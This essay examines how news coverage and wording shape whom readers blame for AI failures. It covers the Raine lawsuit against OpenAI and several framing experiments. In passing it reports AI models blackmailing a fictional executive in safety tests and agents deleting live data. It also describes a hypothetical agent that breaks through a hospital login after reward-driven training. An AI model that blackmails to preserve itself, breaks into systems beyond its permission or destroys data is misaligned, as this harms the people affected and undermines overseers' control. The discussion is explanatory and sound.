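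OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, three months after the complaint. It denied causing Adam's death and pointed to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred all users from seeking help with self-harm or getting around the safeguards. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

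OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use is a weak defence against blame. The people who break a rule against discussing self-harm will mostly be those a safeguard ought to protect, and a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable when its own terms forbid it. OpenAI's other points are more serious because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death and whether its safeguards really did nothing.

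Headlines about OpenAI's answer focused on the weak argument. Ars Technica's was "OpenAI says dead teen violated TOS [terms of service] when he used ChatGPT to plan suicide". The Guardian's "ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology" put OpenAI's word in quotation marks to avoid endorsing it. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI "claims" the teenager circumvented safety features "before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan", which attributes the company's version to the company but states the parents' version as fact. NBC News was more even-handed, reporting that OpenAI "denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame", though the parents had sued OpenAI, and a chatbot cannot be a defendant. None of these headlines mentioned the 100 referrals to help.

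Reporters could not easily settle the dispute. The complaint quoted passages the family's lawyers had chosen. OpenAI said these passages needed more context, but it filed the fuller transcripts under seal. The fairest stories could only set out both versions and explain which parts nobody outside the case could check.

The case is still open. OpenAI supported a request to coordinate the twelve cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The court granted the request on 3 February 2026. It paused all twelve cases until a judge could take over and barred new discovery motions in the meantime, which lengthened the wait for internal documents. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that the stricter law on defective products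 doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a service.

### How often the news holds companies responsible

The Raines' lawsuit gave reporters a named defendant and a detailed accusation. Most AI coverage has neither, and studies of larger samples find that reporters seldom say who is responsible.

Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, randomly sampled 1,500 Austrian news items from 1991 to 2018 that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or AI. Of these, 1,176 covered the subject in enough depth to code. Brantner and Saurwein found 296 claims in these items that somebody was responsible for a problem or ought to solve it, and they recorded who made each claim and whom it was about.

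| Group | Share of claims about this group | Share of claims made by this group |
|---|---|---|
| Business and industry | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| Politicians and government | 23.3% | 5.4% |
| Society and campaign groups | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| Science and education | 7.4% | 30.7% |
| Individuals, such as users and parents | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Journalists and media | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| Courts | 1.4% | 0% |

Industry is well ahead, but the 44.6 per cent does not measure blame, because the definition includes treatment responsibility, or responsibility for solving a problem. A carmaker's promise to make its self-driving cars safer counts as a claim about industry, though such a promise can be good publicity and does not admit that the company caused a problem. People in industry made half of the 132 claims about it, and in 37 of them the speakers were talking about their own responsibility. Journalists made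 only 27 of the 132.

The 296 claims came from only 161 articles, or 13.7 per cent of the sample. Among articles that mentioned a risk, 68.2 per cent held nobody responsible for it. Claims became more common over time, and by 2018 one article in four contained at least one. They were more frequent in articles about algorithms (35.1 per cent) than in those about robots (7.1 per cent), perhaps because critics of algorithms often wrote about a few well-known companies, such as Facebook.

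These results differ greatly from those for Tay, where the press held users responsible far more often than it did Microsoft. The Tay study examined one failure that users had helped to cause, while more than half of the Austrian articles were about robots and many reported no failure. In the Austrian sample, people in industry directed only 7 of their 96 claims at individuals, which may mean that companies rarely blame users until something has gone wrong.

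*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined which ethical concerns about generative AI were raised in New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles, and whom the articles held responsible for creating and for solving them. Societal-level attributions were more common than individual-level ones. This agrees with the low Austrian figure for individuals, but it is only indirect evidence about companies. A sentence that calls for new laws or says that society must adapt makes a societal-level attribution without accusing any company of carelessness.

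The AI Incident Database contains only reports of harm, so it is a closer match for failure stories. Richards and colleagues, who found so few official responses in it, also compared incidents by who had built and deployed the system. The same organisation had done both in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response on file. Incidents whose developer and deployer were both unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, and the responses came from victims, schools and legislators.

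Of the 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements of the kind they were looking for. When companies instead answered questions from journalists or regulators, they often blamed a user or another firm. The developer of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, for example, pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves. Richards and colleagues also found that Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Two cases are weak evidence, but an organisation can probably get Microsoft to answer more easily than a Twitter user can.

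An inattentive driver could be to blame for one crash, but it is easier to blame the company for repeated crashes because the earlier ones gave it warning. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes, some of them into parked emergency vehicles. After one Tesla on Autopilot hit a police car in California, a report described it as the third such crash and raised the question of "why Tesla is allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta".

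### Differences between countries and political leanings

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared the risks that newspapers and websites in six countries associated with AI. They used a language model to find and classify 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Their seven categories include misuse by malicious actors and failures of AI systems, but not carelessness by companies. The study therefore shows which dangers the news emphasised, but gives only indirect evidence of whom it blamed.

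Misuse appeared in 31.1 per cent (United States) to 38.6 per cent (Australia) of articles. System failures were most common in Israel, where they appeared in 21.4 per cent. All six countries therefore had more articles about people doing harm with AI than about AI systems failing. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.1 per cent (Israel) to 44.6 per cent (South Africa) of articles. Such articles can criticise a company's effect on jobs or the environment even when there is no single incident to report.

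Political differences within the United States were just as large. Right-wing outlets mentioned misuse in 43.1 per cent of their articles and left-wing outlets in 36.2 per cent, but they differed on who was to blame. Some right-wing articles accused the government of wanting to "make AI woke", while some left-wing ones raised concerns about AI promoting far-right views. Right-wing outlets contributed only about 460 articles, and the researchers could not collect most articles behind paywalls. A larger study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covered 27 countries and also found that emphasis varied with an outlet's politics.

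These differences could affect which company failures become news. If a chatbot invents a racially diverse set of American founding fathers, one editor might see a story about a biased company, while another sees a software error. Testing this would require coding who each article blames for the same incident, which neither study did.

### Objections to blaming the company

Critics of company-blaming stories can fairly complain that plaintiffs supply much of the material. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families suing OpenAI, issued a press release in October with links to three complaints. It placed a quotation about a child, ending "I can no longer talk to mine", above the text. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* opens with the paintings of a 15-year-old boy who died and his father's account of him. Readers sympathise long before they reach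 any argument about causation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, published the motion to join the cases in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and warned that it was "a partisan presentation".

The number of accusers can also mislead readers. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix point out that they have the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. "Eight states accuse OpenAI" is true, but readers may imagine eight independent investigations.

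A journalist could reply that families have no other way to get a powerful company to respond, and that the company has the complete records and can publish its side. That justifies covering a complaint on the day it is filed, but not dropping the story before the company files its answer, which took three months in the Raine case.

Hindsight is a harder problem because the warnings in one person's messages look unmistakable after a death, but the company received them among a great many others. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Staff could not have read every such conversation closely. But the same estimate weakens any claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It therefore seems much fairer to ask whether OpenAI had a reasonable system for a common emergency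 than whether an employee should have noticed Adam Raine.

Stories about one company can also hide conditions that affect the whole industry. ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. The motion in the Superior Court of California cites a report that about 72 per cent of chatbot users had tried it, so OpenAI would probably face more lawsuits than its rivals even if its product were no worse. The same lawyers had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, in October 2024 over a death. If competition pushes every developer to release models quickly, replacing one careless executive will not change much. Still, competition doesn't excuse a company that failed to take an easy precaution, and a lawsuit has to name a particular defendant. A reporter can mostly answer this objection by asking what other developers did about the same risk.

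The weakest part of these stories is often the assumption that the missing precaution would have worked. If OpenAI had called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, the police might have found no grounds to act. Adam Raine might have turned to someone who could help him if ChatGPT had ended its conversations with him, but he might also have turned to another chatbot or felt abandoned. The 100 referrals OpenAI cites show that one kind of safeguard was not enough, but they are little evidence of whether stronger ones, such as having a trained person step in, would have worked.

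Nobody can rerun either case to see whether a precaution would have changed the outcome, so it is unreasonable to demand certainty. American civil courts generally require only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and a precaution can be worth taking even if it would prevent only one death in ten. A reporter's best available evidence is usually what happened elsewhere, such as whether dangerous replies became rarer after a company introduced the safeguard. Without such evidence, a reporter can state as fact that OpenAI did not alert the police, but the claim that it could have prevented the shooting is still an allegation.

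## How wording changes whom readers blame

Some headlines about Adam Raine's death focused on ChatGPT, others on OpenAI or the boy himself. Psychologists test whether such choices affect whom readers blame by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same event and comparing their judgements. Most of these experiments are not about AI, and their results are clearer than those of the few that are.

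### Accidents with and without a doer

In the best-known experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky (*How much for a transitive?*) gave 236 Stanford students a short account of a restaurant fire involving a diner called Mrs Smith. One version read "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too", and the other read "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". In both, Mrs Smith was reaching for her napkin at that moment, so her part in the fire was clear.

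Students who read that Mrs Smith had toppled the candle rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.01 for those who read the non-agentive version. The averages were about half a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.53). A randomly chosen student from the first group would blame her more than one from the second about 65 per cent of the time. The first group also wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, 36 per cent more than the $689 the second group chose.

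Another 179 students also learned how much an independent panel blamed Mrs Smith. They set the payment at $731 after reading the agentive version and $578 after reading the other, a difference of $153. The panel's rating had a much larger effect. Students set the payment at $974 when the panel rated her blame 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, and at $426 when it rated her blame 1.

Fausey and Boroditsky then tested the effect of wording on an event people already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some of the 589 participants read that he "tore part of the bodice", and others that "part of the bodice tore". They divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39 per cent after the agentive version and 30 per cent after the other, and the effect held even among people who watched the video. Nearly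 all of the extra blame came from chance's share, which was 34 per cent after the agentive version and 43 per cent after the other. The wording did not affect the blame given to Jackson, or the fines people proposed for her and for CBS, the broadcaster.

The restaurant result has held up in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both restaurant studies with a large American sample and got the same findings. Among Croatian students, the agentive version had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* extended the Croatian work to other accidents and found an effect on blame in some of them, but no effect on punishment. English results therefore may not apply to news in other languages.

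Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording shapes blame or blame shapes wording. In records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77 per cent of cases containing the phrase "burned it" and 57 per cent of those containing "it burned". They note that people may have used agentive language about defendants who were more obviously guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation, since people who watched an event and thought the outcome intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee studied more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. They found that writers' use of the passive about themselves differed with the verdict,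 but this is also only a correlation. An editor who writes "AI goes rogue" may likewise have decided who was at fault before choosing the verb.

### Crashes and police killings

Road crashes resemble AI failures more closely than restaurant fires do, because a machine does the damage and a person is usually in charge of it. Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues reviewed 200 news articles about drivers hitting pedestrians and cyclists before running an experiment, published in 2019. According to Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, a summary from Rutgers University, it bothered them that reporters often wrote that a car hit someone, although nobody would write that a hammer did, or that "a pedestrian was hit", which puts the victim first and leaves out the driver.

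In the experiment, people who read ordinary coverage of a crash tended to blame the pedestrian. Those who read a version that focused on the driver and used "crash" instead of "accident" were much less likely to do so. Nira's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020) reports that one change replaced "A car jumped the curb" with "A driver drove over the curb". BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, reports a 30 per cent fall in victim blame but does not explain whether that is a relative fall or one in percentage points. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of grammar.

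Another version added crash statistics and described the road. Its readers moved blame from the pedestrian to the road's design and were more willing to support lower speed limits and safer streets, as Iyengar's findings on thematic stories would predict. By analogy, a report on the PocketOS deletion might draw more attention to the companies by explaining how often agents delete live data and what access customers normally give them than by replacing "went rogue" with a milder verb.

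Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of grammar more cleanly in *Officer-Involved*. In March 2022 they gave 2,402 people a news story about a police killing with one of four sentence structures: active ("a police officer killed a man"), passive, passive with no doer, or intransitive ("a man died"). Some versions also mentioned that the dead man had been holding a weapon. When the story mentioned no weapon, people who read the less direct structures held the officer less responsible, wanted lighter penalties and were more likely to think the killing justified. The effect grew as the wording made the officer's role less clear. These readers also gave a little less money to an organisation that campaigns for police reform. When the story mentioned a weapon, the effects were smaller, probably because the weapon gave readers a separate reason to excuse the officer. The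 two structures that leave the officer out still made a difference, but the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

The same researchers found at least one indirect structure in 36 per cent of television news sentences about police killings, compared with 29 per cent of sentences about killings by civilians. The language of police statements predicted the language of the coverage, which suggests that reporters were copying their source. A station's ownership and political leaning did not explain the difference between the two percentages.

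All these experiments either name a human culprit or leave that person out. The headline "AI assistant deletes 4,000 hotel bookings" instead names a tool as the doer. A reader could blame the tool, the hotel chain, or both.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor (2025) ran the most direct test of AI wording in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They expected agentive wording to matter because earlier researchers had found that readers held radon gas more responsible when a health message made the gas the doer. They recruited 157 students in psychology and linguistics classes and kept the 122 who finished and could remember the story.

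The story concerned "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot made by a company called Health A.I. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." Either way, several people went to hospital, one died, and the families were preparing to sue the company. The students then rated how responsible the company, the chatbot and the patients were, on a scale up to 100. The average ratings hardly differed:

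| Who was responsible | Agentive version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Ratings of Dr. A.I.'s responsibility clustered at 0, 50 and 100, with 0 the most common, so two quite different sets of answers could have the same mean. Petersen and Almor therefore used ordinal regression, which relies only on whether one rating is higher than another. In this analysis, students with little experience of AI gave Dr. A.I. more responsibility after reading the agentive version, while more experienced students did not. They also report that the agentive version reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, and that this effect was stronger among the experienced students.

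The finding about the company would worry critics of AI coverage most, and it is shaky. The paper reports a p-value of 0.036, but the accompanying test statistic, z = −2.01, corresponds to about 0.044, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The direction of the effect is also in doubt. In the model for Dr. A.I.'s responsibility, the statistic for wording is negative, but the one for wording combined with experience is positive. Petersen and Almor take this to mean that agentive wording raised the chatbot's responsibility among inexperienced students. The model for the company has the same two signs, yet they take its negative statistic to mean that agentive wording lowered responsibility. If they coded the two versions the same way in both models, inexperienced students blamed the company more after the agentive version, and only experienced students blamed it less. That would fit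 the averages, which show slightly more blame for the company under agentive wording. Anyone could check this with Petersen and Almor's public data.

Petersen and Almor acknowledge that most of the students were in their first or second year and had little experience of AI. The median self-rating was 10 out of 100, and the 42 students in the higher group on their charts only had to rate themselves above the average of about 20, so they were "experienced" only relative to the others. The two versions also differ in more than grammar. Only the agentive one contains the word "error", and it adds wording that attributes a mind to Dr. A.I., which "tried to" give good advice based on what it "knew".

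The students gave the company, Health A.I., about 70 points overall and the chatbot 49, so even if the published interpretation is right, the results don't show that the wording cleared the company of blame. Both versions ended with the lawsuit, which may have raised the company's score because readers could see whom the families held responsible.

### Neutral articles in human-like language

Hou and colleagues ran a larger study between January and May 2026, with American adults who had no background in computer science. Each participant read a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages long, about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. The researchers made two versions of each packet, one with human-like wording and one with plainer wording. In one article, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and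 make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The edits changed both the verbs and who or what performed the action, so they combined agentive and mentalistic wording.

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI system by how responsible each was in a set of short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergens, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. On average, participants held users most responsible, with a mean rank of about 1.8, followed by developers or deployers at 2.0 and the AI at 2.2. This order probably reflects the scenarios, several of which involve someone who relies on an AI answer without checking it or who sets out to spread false news.

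The human-like wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the ranking of developers, the factor was 6.36 in favour of no effect, so the results were about six times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had an effect in the range the researchers had considered plausible. The factors were 6.67 for users and 7.32 for the AI. All three count as moderate evidence by convention, because they fall between 3 and 10. Twelve of the study's 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

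The evidence is weaker for language models alone, the subject of most AI failure stories. The factor was 4.91 for developers but below 3 for users and for the AI. Even the factor for developers dropped to 2.60, which the researchers count as inconclusive, when they assumed that any effect would be about half as large. The study therefore suggests that a large immediate effect on developers is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

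Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI to check that a single reading session could change opinions. One article was Anthropic's report on the tests in which its models blackmailed a fictional executive. On a five-point scale, these readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The researchers did not compare these changes with those in a control group. But people who had read the neutral articles became slightly more positive on both questions, so answering the questions can't explain the falls.

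The danger articles did not noticeably change how readers ranked users or developers, with Bayes factors of 4.83 and 3.27 in favour of no change. The factor for the AI, 2.21, was inconclusive. Reading that a model had resorted to blackmail made people more pessimistic about AI, but they did not excuse the company or the user when a chatbot got something wrong. Hou and colleagues also report that these readers afterwards used more human-like language to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation. They call this evidence strong, but the reported factor, 2.671, would be weak on their own scale.

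### Why the two AI studies differ

The most important difference is where the wording appeared. Petersen and Almor changed the description of a failure and then asked about that failure. Hou and colleagues changed the language of background articles and then asked about other incidents, which they described in the same way to everyone. A reader might well blame Dr. A.I. for an error and still judge the restaurant's chatbot no differently. If so, both results could be right, and Petersen and Almor's design is the better guide to how the wording of a single news story affects blame for the failure it reports.

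Ratings also capture changes that rankings miss. If a reader lowers a company's responsibility from 80 to 60 while leaving the AI at 40, the company still ranks first. Averaging ranks over several scenarios helps, but it can't recover a shift that never changed any reader's ranking. Combining "developer or deployer" into one choice hides any shift in blame between the two. In the restaurant scenario, the restaurant could count as the deployer or as the user.

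Sample size favours Hou and colleagues. For two equal groups, a common rule gives the number of people needed in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

With about 61 students per group, Petersen and Almor could reliably detect only effects of around 0.5 or larger, as large as the one in the restaurant fire. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people in each of their combined groups, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.2. Small studies miss real effects, and their significant results are more likely to be exaggerated or flukes. That risk is greater when an effect appears only after researchers take into account a second variable, such as experience.

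Neither the Dr. A.I. experiment nor the larger study provides good evidence that agentive wording protects companies from blame. The Dr. A.I. experiment addressed the better question, but the larger study's results are more reliable.

### Whether blaming the AI excuses people

In December 2020 more than 1,300 resident doctors at Stanford's medical centre learned that only seven of them were in the first round of Covid vaccinations, while some administrators and remote workers were included. Managers apologised and attributed the mistake to a "very complex" algorithm. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes the protest that followed, at which doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs reading "We don't trust them". They blamed the software and evidently still blamed the managers too.

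Joo ran three studies to test whether people who see a mind in an AI system blame it more, and whether they then blame people less. She collected the data early in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In the first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the scale went with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

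In Joo's second study, some of the 163 participants read about a vaccine-allocation AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. News reporters don't humanize AI to this degree, yet the description raised perceived mind only from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. Participants who read it blamed the AI more, by about two-thirds of a point on a scale of the same length. They did not blame the programmer, company or government any less. Those ratings rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

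In the second study, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone as much as they liked. In the third, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the parties. When the AI was called Tony and described as fond of the guitar, participants held it more responsible for showing violent videos to a three-year-old, and the company less. Both effects were modest (d of 0.35 and −0.34). They were significant only on one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in a single direction, and would have missed the 0.05 threshold on the usual two-tailed tests.

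Joo calls the loss of company blame "moral scapegoating" but urges caution because the loss depended on how she measured blame. Much of it follows from dividing a fixed total, since anyone who gives more blame to the AI must give less to someone else. People do not naturally treat blame as a fixed total. In the Dr. A.I. experiment, the average ratings for the company, the chatbot and the patients add up to more than 160. Shares matter when something is limited, such as compensation or headline space, but they are a poor measure of whether readers have stopped holding a company responsible.

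It also matters which person escapes blame. The question in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) came from *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. The auction house said an algorithm had created it, but a group of French artists had chosen, printed and sold the picture, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer had put online.

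Epstein and colleagues told two groups about a similar process for making a picture. One group read about a tool that an artist used, and the other about an AI artist that acted on its own. Some participants learned that the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. With either outcome, participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning program, and less to the human artist. When dividing $400,000 in rewards or fines, they also gave the technologist more and the human artist less.

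The artist's role is most like that of the user or deployer in a story about an AI failure, and the technologist's is most like the developer's. If the result carries over, describing the hotel's assistant as an independent agent would shift blame away from the hotel chain and its employee but draw attention to the software company that built the assistant. That would be nearly the opposite of the complaint that human-like wording shields AI companies. The effect is plausible because a reader who thinks a machine acted by itself may ask who made it that way.

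Epstein and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the experiment. The AI artist was described in more human-like terms, but it also did more by itself. Readers who gave the human artist less responsibility may have believed that the human had done less. News stories raise the same problem. Saying that an agent deleted a database without asking anyone is agentive wording, but it also tells readers what happened, and someone who blames the operator less after reading it may be reasoning soundly.

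These studies show fairly consistently that seeing a mind in an AI system leads people to blame it more. Whether it also reduces the blame on people depends on who those people are and on whether the researcher makes participants divide a fixed amount of blame. A company that is blamed slightly less can still be blamed the most. In all three of Joo's studies, participants blamed the AI less than the human parties, even when it had a name and hobbies.

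### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would take a realistic report of one failure and change only the wording. It could use the deleted hotel bookings, with headlines that name the assistant, the hotel chain or nobody as having deleted them. The article underneath would be identical, so it would give readers no reason to think the assistant had acted more independently in one version than in another. A separate comparison would add "panics and" to the headline about the assistant, to distinguish the effect of mentalistic wording from that of agentive wording.

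Half the readers in each group should also learn that the chain had no backup. This would show whether a single relevant fact affects blame more than the grammar does, as the panel's verdict did in the restaurant experiment. It would also test whether wording matters most when readers know little, as the police study suggests.

The questions would need to cover the assistant, the employee, the hotel chain and the software company separately. Participants should rate each one freely before dividing a fixed sum in compensation, because Joo got different results from the two methods. They should also say separately who caused the loss, who deserves moral blame and who should put it right, because a single question about responsibility would not distinguish between the three.

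An effect of 0.1 would be small for one reader but could matter across an audience of millions. Detecting it would take about 1,600 people per headline, by the rule above. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and repeat the test with several failures, since a result about hotel bookings might not hold for a death. They could also send some participants similar headlines over several weeks, because Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may have an effect that a single sitting does not.

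If the hotel chain's free rating falls when the assistant becomes the subject of the headline, the wording excuses the chain. If only the assistant's rating rises, readers are blaming the assistant more without blaming the chain any less.

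## What coverage teaches the public about misalignment

Readers who decide whom to blame for an AI failure usually also form some idea of why it happened, and therefore what to expect next. Suppose a health charity tells an AI agent to collect waiting times from every hospital website in the country. One hospital keeps its figures behind a staff login. The agent finds a flaw in the login page, gets in and copies the figures. The case resembles the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, where OpenAI's agents were also gathering data.

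Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. For example, the developer might set the agent thousands of practice tasks and reward it whenever it returns a complete and accurate table. If the practice websites have dead links and badly designed forms, the agent earns more reward when it keeps looking for a way round them. The developer wants that persistence because customers do. But if the scoring doesn't distinguish between getting round a dead link and getting round a login, the agent learns to treat both as obstacles.

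### Three explanations of the break-in

The agent had no reason to attack hospitals that publish their figures openly, and another model trained in the same way might well break into the closed website. A "rogue" story suggests instead that the agent turned malicious or developed wishes of its own, so a reader might expect it to attack the open websites too, and might think the danger had passed once the company withdrew that model. The story does at least make clear that nobody asked for the break-in. Researchers also test models for deception and for resistance to being shut down, so the fear of malicious AI is not pure fantasy, but malice isn't needed to explain this break-in.

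A story that blames users suggests that somebody tricked the agent or told it to hack. Readers could reasonably conclude that honest customers have nothing to worry about, even though the charity was one.

Stories that blame the company come closest to the technical explanation, because the developer designed the scoring, but they tend to imply that the company skipped a known fix. Software that keeps the agent away from login pages would fix this break-in, and a developer that left it out may well deserve blame. Even with that software, the agent would have the habit of taking data without permission, and might next take the figures from a private spreadsheet that a hospital had left unprotected.

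Removing the habit is harder. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A company could therefore apply this training, check the model in conversation and still release an agent that breaks into hospital systems.

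*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. This describes the hospital agent much better than "rogue" does. The part of the definition that requires the system's objectives to remain grounded in human design fits less well, because nobody designed the agent's disregard for logins, which came from its training.

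### How Americans picture AI

The largest study of how the public imagines AI began before most of the "rogue" stories. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers in twelve months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were tools and brains (10 per cent each), followed by search engines (9 per cent), assistants (8 per cent) and robots, including the Terminator (8 per cent). Only 0.5 per cent compared AI to a thief.

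The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period, as measured with AnthroScore, the program that compares human and non-human pronouns. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent, which suggests that any mind these people were learning to see in AI was mostly a friendly one.

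The warmth scores should be treated with some caution. Cheng and colleagues calculated them by comparing the language of each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness, but this method rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and "a forever friend" as cold. The growth of "friend" and "teacher" is easier to trust because it depends on which metaphor people chose.

A few answers came close to the technical idea of misalignment. About 2 per cent compared AI to an animal, and one described teaching a dog tricks, where "you show it how to do something and reward it for doing good things". Someone who thinks of AI this way can easily understand how an agent might learn the wrong lesson from a reward. But the question was how AI works, not why it fails, and a person who normally thinks of AI as a calculator may still accept a story about an AI that went rogue.

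### Polls after the September disclosures

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September, a week after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare break-in. Even after a summer of "rogue" headlines, 52 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

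Respondents could not choose companies. In separate questions, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. A person can both fear criminals and distrust OpenAI, so a question with only two options misses some of what people think, much as Joo's fixed total of blame did.

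People who worry more about misuse can also worry about misalignment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" is a strong word for these results, since only 17 per cent were "almost certain" that AI could do so, and 26 per cent thought AI leaders' warnings about it were a marketing stunt.

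The phrasing of a poll question makes a large difference. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The share in the Politico poll was about twice as large, but it also included people who saw a moderate chance. ABC News reported that 73 per cent saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", which was the most feared of the reported dangers, ahead of job losses at 65 per cent, and the one most similar to the summer's news.

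"AI hacking" is as ambiguous in a poll as in a headline. Some people may have imagined an agent acting alone, and others a criminal using one. The poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC has a similar problem. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That could mean restraining a machine with bad intentions or making companies test their products.

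The polls are good evidence of how much people worry about AI, but they tell us little about whether people understand misalignment. Nobody seems to have asked the public why an AI system would act on its own. Someone who thinks the hospital agent was evil could therefore answer every poll question the same way as someone who thinks its training rewarded the wrong thing.

### Whether coverage caused these beliefs

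Researchers have measured news content separately from what people believe, and the link between the two is mostly an inference. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) is sometimes useful to people who argue for such a link because it offers an index of "AI anxiety" based on 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Europe and the United States. The paper, from the University of Málaga, uses the term for a distorted picture of AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans, close to the one in a "rogue" story.

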